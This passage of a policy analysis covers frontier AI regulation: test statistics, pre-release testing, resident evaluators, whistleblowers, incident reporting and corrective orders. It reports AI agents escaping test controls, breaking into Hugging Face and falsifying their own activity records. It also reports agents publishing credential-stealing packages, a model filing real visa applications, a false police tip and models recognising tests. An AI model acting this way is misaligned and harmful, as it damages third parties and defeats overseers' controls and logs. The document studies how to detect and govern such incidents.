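A clean test record also proves less than it seems to. If a model has the same probability *p* of failing in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the failure rate that would make a clean record only 5% likely, so it is the solution to (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this limit is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, an approximation called the rule of three.

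If Alder's model gets through 300 trials without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. But if Alder's employees give the model 100,000 jobs a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 1,000 failures daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in *n* trials would raise the limit from about 3/*n* to roughly 4.7/*n*.

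The trials also have to be independent. If the evaluator produced the 300 trials by rewording ten questions 30 times each, they might provide little more information than ten independent trials, and the limit would then be about 26%. The limit also applies only to conditions like those of the test. Attackers don't choose their questions at random, and they keep the ones that work. A developer that changes the model, gives it new tools or lets it run for days instead of minutes needs new trials. If the model behaved well because it recognised the test, even three million trials would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

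### Voluntary and compulsory testing

The federal government tests models before release under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House first proposed 90 days. The order says that nothing in its section on this process authorises compulsory licensing.

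| Scheme | Compulsory? | Who tests, and for what | When | If the model looks dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | No | Government, for hacking ability | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Officials can advise |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes | CAISI, for severe risks | Before release, within a legal time limit | CAISI can recommend changes |
| Anthropic's June framework | Yes | The developer, then an outside evaluator, for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and automated-research risks | Developer's results at release, outside reviews regularly | Options include fines and a bar on further releases |
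| Amodei's November outline | Yes | Government agencies or licensed private testers | Risk assessments also cover training and internal use | Government can block the model under set conditions |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Department of Energy, for a wide range of risks | Before release | No release without taking part |

The voluntary scheme is already running, and testers can find many serious software-hacking abilities in a month with a finished model. But companies can decline to take part, and the order doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities act as independent assessors. This would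 lengthen each review somewhat, but the delay seems worthwhile because the public can't see the test.

Anthropic's framework doesn't require an outside evaluator to finish examining a new model before the developer sells it. The evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which may predate the model. This is weaker than the comparison with aviation in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with the framework, which says that frontier models, like aircraft, should undergo testing and auditing, and that government should be able to block their release. OpenAI's blueprint puts a government test before release, but the developer can go ahead if CAISI doesn't finish in time.

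Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal would give testers the most access. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, Biometric Update reports. Officials don't need to hold that much for most tests. A better rule would keep the legal right of access but have officials test on the developer's premises, starting with an earlier checkpoint of the model so that testing isn't confined to the last month before release.

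### Evaluators who work inside the company

Amodei's September essay called for outside evaluators with "employee-like access", and the November outline would require them by law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that such evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it describes. They might see, for example, that staff were ignoring an alert or had skipped a test to meet a deadline.

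Anthropic let its first team of outside evaluators into the company in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish.

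OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. Apollo's team of six will work there for four months. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

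On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating the terms and seeking strict control over publication, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, although both companies dispute parts of that account. Their concern about trade secrets is reasonable, but a company can refuse whatever it granted by contract once the contract ends. METR has acknowledged that this affects evaluators. In its spring assessment, it let companies withdraw silently and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It says its need for good working relationships affected such decisions.

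Nuclear inspectors have a much stronger position. The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. Its rules give them the same access as regular employees and forbid the plant from warning staff that an inspector is coming. The inspectors attend meetings, read maintenance records and watch repairs, so they see how the plant runs on an ordinary day.

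Inspectors on site can still miss a problem. At Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where acid ate into the reactor lid, NRC staff knew of some symptoms, including acid deposits and air filters that kept clogging with rust, but nobody connected them in time. The NRC generally limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, because people who share a workplace for years tend to accept each other's explanations.

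Large banks offer a closer comparison, since their risks are also hidden in software and change daily. About 65 federal examiners worked on site at JPMorgan in 2012, when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had kept important information from the examiners and that the examiners had failed to follow up on warnings such as repeated breaches of risk limits. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had already found its supervisors too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

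"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell says of METR's team in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He is probably right that they will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. The JPMorgan example suggests that even sixty wouldn't be enough by themselves. A second team, based at the regulator and with no daily contact with the company, should review the resident team's findings and ask why it dropped a concern. Rotating out a third of the residents each year would limit friendships with company staff without losing everyone's knowledge at once. Like licensed evaluators, residents would also need a legal right of access and private contact with the regulator.

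### Whistleblowers

Resident evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, that fear makes evaluators less effective. Clear legal rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would reduce it.

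Ordinary whistleblower law often protects only people who report illegal conduct. For example, a federal trade secrets statute lets an employee disclose a secret to a government official in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Training a dangerous model may not break any law, so an employee who reports it may not be protected.

California's SB 53 goes further by protecting employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor or a product engineer who discovered a problem would have to rely on the state's general law. New York's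 general labour law covers more people, including former employees and many contractors, and protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

The European Union's AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025, and the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and an employer that punishes someone who made a report has to prove that it had another reason. This is strong protection for workers in the EU, but an engineer in San Francisco could hardly rely on it to get a job back.

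Section 113 of the June draft of the American bill covered whistleblowers, as DLA Piper notes. It applied to the whole industry, and whistleblowers could not sign away its protections. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no similar section. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no avenue for reporting a violation. That slightly overstates the problem, because employees, as members of the public, could use the bill's confidential channel for incidents. But the bill would not help an employee whose company found out and fired them.

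The sponsors may have expected another bill to fill the gap. Obernolte co-sponsors the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security flaws, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a danger, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November and will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

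Restoring the June section to the FRONTIER Act would be simpler than waiting for a second bill. Congress should extend it to the staff of outside evaluators, who might not be employees or contractors of the developer, and protect anyone who reports a serious danger on reasonable grounds, even if the report turns out to be wrong. Developers can fairly argue that model weights and weapons details should not be made public. The law could therefore protect disclosures of that material only when they go to cleared officials, and void any contract that forbids employees to speak to those officials. Anthropic already supports a ban on such contracts in its June framework, so it would find it hard to object.

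## Reporting incidents and detecting harm that builds up slowly

Incident rules require developers to tell officials when a model has caused trouble, which officials shouldn't have to learn from whistleblowers and resident evaluators. The United States has few such rules. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that no federal law generally requires an AI company to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it has caused concrete harm. Public companies must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, but a model can do something alarming in a test without affecting investors.

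### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents running on those models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents were involved, and some 700 of them joined the attack, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Some also falsified the records of their activity. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way.

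OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and reported it to the EU's AI Office. Another company might have kept quiet, so it matters whether the law would have required that company to report.

### What developers must report, and how fast

The last column of the table gives the most likely answer for the Hugging Face breach if each rule had applied in July.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Hugging Face breach |
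|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Weight theft or loss of control that injures someone, a catastrophe, or some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably not |
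| EU AI Act | Death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | Probably not, read literally |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | Same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest | AI Office | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Unauthorised access to weights, any loss of control, a catastrophe, or some deception | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Under Secretary of Commerce, or police in urgent cases | Very likely |
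| FRONTIER Act, November revision | No bill text yet | No bill text yet | No bill text yet | Unknown |
| Moran's bill | Evading oversight, resisting shutdown, weight theft, or certain dangerous capabilities | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce | Yes, if the bill covered the models |
| Anthropic's framework | Much the same as California | 15 days | A federal agency | Probably not |

Suppose Alder, the invented market leader, learns of a breach at noon on Monday 1 March 2027. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act would give it until noon on Thursday 4 March. The Code of Practice would give it until Saturday 6 March, and Moran's bill until Monday 8 March. California's law and Anthropic's framework would give it until 16 March.

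The Code's deadlines run from the moment a company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. The company must then update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final version within 60 days of resolving it. This seems the best way to get reports quickly, because the first report can be short and the company doesn't have to guess at causes. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June. The bill would similarly let companies file an initial report and add to it later, according to his press release, published in the Gladewater Mirror as *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The Department of Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional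 leaders about the most serious cases.

### Applying the definitions to the breach

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's law require physical harm or a catastrophe to have already happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nothing suggests that the Hugging Face breach injured anyone, so it does not appear to meet that test.

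The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Agents that falsify their own records arguably do this. The law excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion might not apply. The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a developer that doesn't want to report can easily convince itself that the deception doesn't show this. California's governor has since ordered state agencies to recommend a new definition that would cover incidents like this one.

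New York adopted California's definition of an incident when it amended the RAISE Act. An earlier version of the act tied incidents to a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes New York's 72-hour reporting deadline as a way to let state authorities respond promptly. The deadline is much shorter than California's, but it doesn't apply to incidents that the definition leaves out.

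The EU AI Act wasn't written for this kind of event either. The drafters defined "serious incident" before they added rules for general-purpose models. Of the harms the definition lists, only serious harm to property could plausibly cover the breach, and LawAI explains that "property" seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, neither of which binds the courts, add serious cybersecurity breaches. The guidelines give the example of a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, so a breach apparently counts even when the attacker is the model itself.

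It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company has never sold in Europe. The Act generally applies to models on the EU market, and the internal model was not on it. Sol's involvement probably solved that problem, because the Code covers incidents to which a model contributed indirectly. If the internal model had been the only one involved, OpenAI would have had a respectable argument for not reporting the incident. OpenAI did not report an incident in May, in which its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

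The July text of the FRONTIER Act does much better. It copies California's four categories but removes the requirement that weight theft or loss of control hurt somebody. But the bill never defines "loss of control", so a developer could argue that agents told to hack were following instructions and so were not out of control. It also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the internal model exceeded that threshold. LawAI recommends requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training.

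Moran's bill would cover attempts to evade human oversight, a description that fits the breach well. But the Department of Commerce would first have to designate which models the bill covers, and it might not know that an unreleased model exists.

Anthropic's proposal keeps California's condition that loss of control must cause death or injury. It would therefore probably not have required Anthropic to report its own mishap this year, though the company did tell the government about it. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

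Federal agencies published the clearest definition in October, in voluntary guidance. It defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. It applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected, but excludes cases in which an attacker directed the agent. Both the visa applications and the Hugging Face breach seem to qualify. Congress could use this wording to fill the gap in the FRONTIER Act.

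A definition based on observable events is also easier to enforce. Officials can establish from logs whether an agent left its test environment, but they can't easily prove that a company should have concluded that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

### When the clock starts

Every deadline in the table depends on the developer noticing the incident. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Detection took about two months, and a 72-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by a few days at most.

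A short deadline could even make detection worse, because a company that doesn't look for incidents has none to report. LawAI proposes a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, the deadline runs from when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay the report until an internal inquiry ends. But the Act does not penalise a company for learning nothing. Regulators could check detection as they might check evaluators, by arranging for a few harmless incidents to be planted and recording how long the developer takes to find them.

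### Near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots.

In response, the FAA started a confidential reporting system in 1975. NASA took it over the next year because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally imposes no penalty for it, though accidents and crimes don't qualify. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

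For AI, a near miss might be an agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails because a server happens to be down. If one such attempt in 50 succeeds, a regulator that hears only about the successes will see 2% of the evidence about which safeguards are weak, and only after something has gone wrong. Regulators in other fields already collect such evidence. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and that the Basel II banking rules treat near misses as data for managing risk.

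The objection to requiring reports of near misses is that there would be too many. In the earlier illustration, Alder's employees gave its model 100,000 jobs a day. If safeguards block something forbidden once in every 10,000 jobs, that is ten events a day, or 3,650 a year from a single company. Officials would soon stop reading the reports. It would be better to require individual reports only when luck or the last safeguard prevented an incident, and monthly counts by type for the rest. LawAI would add any event that the developer considers important for public safety. The October guidance defines near misses too, but reporting them is voluntary.

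### Who reports, and to whom

Developers know the most about their models, but they are sometimes the last to find out what those models have done. In the Philadelphia case, the police had the false tip more than two months before Anthropic told them where it came from. A reporting system therefore needs a channel for victims, users and other companies, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) suggests. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report confidentially. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could choose which reports from the public to read.

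A developer also needs to know where to send its report. From January, a serious incident could require separate reports to California, New York and the AI Office, with different deadlines and forms. The White House's task force has said that developers must also disclose incidents to the federal government immediately, though no statute backs that demand. The task force has put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. The October guidance provides separate channels to NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA.

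A single federal form sent to every agency legally entitled to see it would spare engineers much duplicate work during an emergency. Europe has simplified its system a little. Under a 2026 amendment, some providers now report directly to the AI Office instead of national authorities, with the same deadlines, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

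NASA's experience suggests that developers should report near misses to a body other than the regulator. CAISI is a natural choice because these reports depend on candour and it can't punish developers. Serious incidents should go straight to the regulator because they may require action that day.

### Confidentiality

In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Trahan, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the FRONTIER Act, said the July breach was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But under the bill's July text, OpenAI's report would have been confidential. Officials with a need to know and state attorneys general who opted in could read it. Congress and the president would receive anonymised totals once a year, starting by 1 January 2028.

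There are good reasons for some secrecy. A useful report describes exactly which safeguard failed, and that information could also help a hacker. Hoefer points out that the report also records what engineers knew and when, which could help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. Lawyers who expect a report to be used in court will advise the company to write as little as possible.

California may share reports with its own agencies and the federal government, but not with other developers, even those whose models have the same flaw. Similarly, in 1974 only United's pilots had heard about the mountain. LawAI wants officials to be able to send confidential alerts to exposed companies. Frontier developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have a voluntary agreement to share vulnerabilities and threats, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*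 (2025) found that details of how they use it are unclear.

American accident investigation offers a reasonable compromise on lawsuits. Nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, but victims can still prove the facts in other ways. An AI law could protect incident reports in the same way. It should probably not copy the pilots' exemption from penalties in full, because that exemption protects individuals who made an honest mistake, and a company could use it to excuse a risk it chose to take. The EU's Code provides only that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The regulator could add that it will treat prompt reporting as evidence of good faith.

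The public needs a short anonymised account of each serious incident, published within perhaps 90 days, as well as annual totals. These accounts would let outside researchers check whether companies were fixing the right things.

### Who investigates

California's Office of Emergency Services can receive incident reports but has no specific power to investigate them. A report need only cover when the incident happened, why the law applies to it, whether the company was using the model internally and, briefly, what happened. The office can't require a follow-up. LawAI recommends letting the office compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts, and require developers to preserve evidence for five years.

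Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could require extra information by regulation, and licensed evaluators could investigate an incident at the largest developers. Neither is ideal as the main investigator, because they would be investigating their own mistakes if the Under Secretary's rules were too weak or an evaluator had approved the safeguard that failed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency that would look for root causes and recommend improvements. With only a handful of serious incidents a year, the agency could be a small permanent team that calls in reserve experts.

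Investigators will need reliable logs. Because some of the agents in the July breach falsified their own records, developers should store a second copy of the logs where the agents can't reach it. The October guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did and stronger controls before the system runs again.

### Harm that never becomes an incident

Suppose fraudsters use Alder's model to write messages that cheat 40,000 people a year out of an average of $5,000 each. The total loss is $200 million, but the thefts are handled as separate cases by many different police forces, and none comes near the $1 billion threshold that the American definitions set for a single incident. Or suppose Alder's chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice about medicines once in every million conversations. If it has 300 million conversations a day, 300 people receive that advice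 daily, and most will never find out it was wrong.

Dependence on chatbots is even harder to detect, because there may be no event to report. If someone gradually stops seeing friends and talks to a chatbot instead, the harm has no single date. The EU's definition covers serious harm to even one person's health, so a death could require a report there, but only after someone connects it to the model.

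A frontier AI regulator can leave most of this to consumer, health and financial authorities, which are better placed to act on it. But those authorities can't see how people use the models, and the regulator already supervises the companies that can. ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system* describes a report warning that Britain's science department had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. The report called for the government to learn of new harms through reporting instead of from the news, and to look for early signs of larger ones.

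### Where the evidence could come from

Complaints are the cheapest source of information about harm, but few people complain. Keith Anderson, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, estimated in 2021 that fewer than 5% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Victims of AI-assisted fraud may not know that AI was involved, so complaint forms should include questions about the messages they received as well as about AI.

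Developers' usage data covers far more people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people. No hospital or survey could have produced this figure. The figure doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone worse, since many people in distress look for somebody to talk to. OpenAI also chose the definition and did the counting itself. A regulator could fix the definitions in advance and require the same figures from every large developer each quarter.

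Hospital and police records describe outcomes rather than conversations with chatbots, but they reveal a new cause of harm only if someone writes it down. In the summer of 2019, American doctors noticed a cluster of severe lung injuries among people who vaped. By the following February, more than 2,800 people had been hospitalised or had died. A diagnostic code for vaping-related illness came into use that April, long after the peak. Adding a question about chatbots to a sample of emergency-room and police forms now would be cheap and would provide a baseline for later comparison.

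Surveys can reach people who never complain. In a four-week trial in 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied 981 people and found that those who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Asking the same people the same questions every few months would at least show which came first.

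Researchers can also read a random sample of conversations, with names removed, and judge whether harm occurred. This doesn't depend on victims reporting harm or on how the developer defines it. But the sample may need to be very large. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about one harmful conversation. Software could pick out suspicious conversations for people to check, as long as they also check some that it didn't pick.

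### How long it takes to notice a doubling

Random variation limits how quickly any of these sources can reveal a change. Suppose a harm normally occurs ten times a month, and a new model doubles that to twenty. If cases occur independently, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* cases is e^(−λ)λ^*k*/*k*!, where λ is the expected number.

Suppose the regulator wants an alarm that goes off no more than 5% of the time when nothing has changed and at least 80% of the time when the harm has doubled. If it expects ten reports in a normal month, it has to set the alarm at 16. A normal month produces 16 or more reports about 4.9% of the time, and a month at the doubled rate about 84% of the time. With nine expected reports, the alarm would catch a doubling 79% of the time, and with eight, 73% of the time, though a common approximation puts the figure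 for eight at about 80%. So the regulator needs roughly eight to ten expected reports, however long it takes to collect them.

That depends on how many cases anyone reports.

| Share of cases reported | Expected reports per month before the change | Months to reach ten expected reports | Extra cases by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| One in two | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| One in ten | 1 | 10 | 100 |
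| 6% | 0.6 | About 17 | About 170 |

If the regulator accepts eight expected reports, the wait falls to eight months when one case in ten is reported. Testing every month instead wouldn't solve the problem. With one expected report a month, the alarm has to be set at four reports, and a doubling of cases would set it off only about 14% of the time in any given month.

Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. An alarm with a 4.9% chance of going off falsely each month has about a 45% chance of doing so at least once in a year. A regulator that watched 20 kinds of harm, each with ten expected reports a month, would have almost 12 false alarms a year, and its staff would learn to ignore them. Raising the threshold from 16 reports to 20 cuts the yearly chance of a false alarm for each harm to about 4%, but it also delays detection. If the expected number of reports doubled, the alarm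 would have only a 53% chance of going off in the first month and a 78% chance within two. That delay seems acceptable if the alarm only starts an inquiry.

The number of users also changes. If Alder's user base grows by half and the risk to each user stays the same, the expected count rises from 10 to 15, and the chance of reaching 16 in a month rises to 43%. The regulator should compare reports per million users, or per million hours of use, which it can do only if developers supply those numbers. Changes in reporting habits are harder to correct for. If a television documentary raises the share of victims who complain from one in ten to one in five, the number of reports doubles with no change in the harm. Cases also come in clusters, for instance when one criminal gang sends thousands of messages, which makes false alarms more common than the Poisson formula predicts. The regulator usually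 needs a second source, such as a survey, to tell whether the harm itself has increased.

### What drug regulators have learned

The 6% row in the table comes from medicine. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of how often drug side effects are reported and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. Doctors are trained and have a form to fill in, so AI users may well report an even smaller share of the problems they see.

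Drug regulators often don't know how many people take a drug, so they compare the share of reports about that drug that mention a particular problem with the share for all other drugs. Suppose 40 of 1,000 complaints about Alder's chatbot mention dependence, compared with 100 of 10,000 complaints about its competitors' chatbots. The shares are 4% and 1%, so the ratio is four. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio of two or more is worth a closer look if there are at least three cases and the result passes a basic test of statistical significance. This method would be useful for spotting one bad model, but if every company's chatbot encouraged dependence equally, the ratio would stay at one and the method would miss the problem.

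Voluntary reports work best for unusual injuries. The birth defects that thalidomide caused were so rare and distinctive that a few doctors could recognise the pattern. Merck's painkiller Vioxx, sold from 1999 to 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks. These are common among the older people who took it, so few doctors had reason to blame the drug. Merck withdrew it after a clinical trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those on a placebo. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that searches insurance and medical records for such effects instead of waiting for reports.

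Loneliness, depression and fraud were common before chatbots, so complaints alone will probably never show how much chatbots add to them. Linking everyone's chat records to their medical records would be an alarming invasion of privacy. A panel of perhaps 50,000 volunteers who agreed to share both would be more acceptable. Developers could also release some new features to a random half of users first, and compare how the two groups were doing a few months later.

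### What incident databases contain

Public databases of AI incidents already exist, but they can't do this job. The AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news stories and volunteer editors, passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. It lists both alleged and proven harms, including deepfake scams, driverless car crashes, wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, and chatbots that encouraged self-harm. Stanford's AI Index, which uses the database's figures, counted 233 incidents for 2024, up 56% from the year before. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate monitor that collects news articles automatically and also covers hazards that have not yet caused harm.

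The increase in 2024 could reflect more harm, more people using AI or more journalists writing about it, and the databases don't contain the information needed to distinguish between these causes. They also rarely include incidents inside a company unless the company disclosed them. They are mainly useful to a regulator as a list of things that have gone wrong at least once, which it can use to decide what to count. Confidential incident reports would add what the news leaves out, particularly near misses, and developers' usage figures would let officials turn the counts into rates.

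## Acting on a warning: orders, penalties and appeals

An incident report or a rise in complaints suggests that something is wrong but usually doesn't prove it. Officials then need a response that is strong enough to prevent harm and that they can justify on the evidence they have.

### How much proof each response needs

| Response | Proof that should be enough | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of wrongly holding back |
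|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Any specific reason to ask, such as an odd test result | Some staff time | Officials miss a danger while it is cheap to fix |
| Required correction | Reasonable belief that a particular safeguard is too weak | Engineering time, perhaps a later release | The weakness stays until someone exploits it |
| Fine | More likely than not that the company broke a rule | Money, which a court can order repaid, and reputation | Other companies treat the rule as optional |
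| Limit on use | Reasonable belief, from a test others can repeat, that one use is dangerous | Some customers lose a feature | Attackers keep the ability |
| Suspended release | Reasonable belief for a few weeks, more likely than not for longer | Lost sales, and disruption for every customer | Severe harm, and no way back if the weights are public |
| Suspended training | More likely than not that the finished model would be too dangerous to keep, even unreleased | Idle chips and a lost lead over rivals | Thieves may steal the model, or it may escape, before any release |

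A fine concerns something that has already happened, so officials can take months to establish the facts, whereas a restriction depends on a forecast. Nobody could prove that a catastrophe was more likely than not, so a law that required such proof would never allow a suspension. To restrict a model, officials should instead have to prove facts they can test, such as that the model writes working attack code and that users can get past its safeguards.

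The size of the possible harm also affects whether a suspension is justified. Suppose the newest model from Alder, the invented market leader, brings in a fifth of the company's $10 billion yearly revenue. Suspending it for 45 days would cost Alder about $250 million in sales. That is worth paying to prevent a $1 billion accident if the chance of the accident is above about 25%, or to prevent a $10 trillion pandemic if the chance is above about 1 in 40,000. This leaves out customers' losses, which could be larger than Alder's. The bigger problem is that officials could justify suspending any model by imagining a terrible enough disaster, so they should also have to identify a specific way the harm could happen and show test evidence for it.

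Aviation regulators have both underreacted and overreacted to warnings. After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December, the agency estimated that the unrepaired fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second crash killed 157 people three months later. In April 2010, European authorities closed most of the continent's airspace for about six days because of volcanic ash, and airlines lost roughly $1.7 billion. The rule was to avoid all ash because regulators and engine makers had not agreed how much an engine could tolerate. Flights resumed once they had set a limit. If an AI regulator has no agreed tests when a warning arrives, it will face the same choice between doing too little and stopping everything.

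Suspending training is relatively easy to reverse, because a developer can restart from its last checkpoint and use the chips for other work in the meantime. Amodei said Anthropic's recent delay in pretraining helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests a pause can be useful. A compulsory pause would still be expensive. If it idled half of Alder's AI spending for 90 days, it would cost about $1.7 billion.

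### Corrective orders

The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives officials few options between asking questions and ordering a suspension, since nobody has a clear power to order a repair when a weak safeguard does not threaten an imminent catastrophe. Bullock found the same gap in the June draft. He thought officials might try to fill it through their general power to write rules, but warned that courts have become sceptical of agencies that do this.

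Trahan's revision of 19 November would add corrective orders, which should meet Fathom's request for a way to close gaps early. The revision's bill text has not been published yet, so the standard of proof, the deadlines and the right of appeal are still unspecified.

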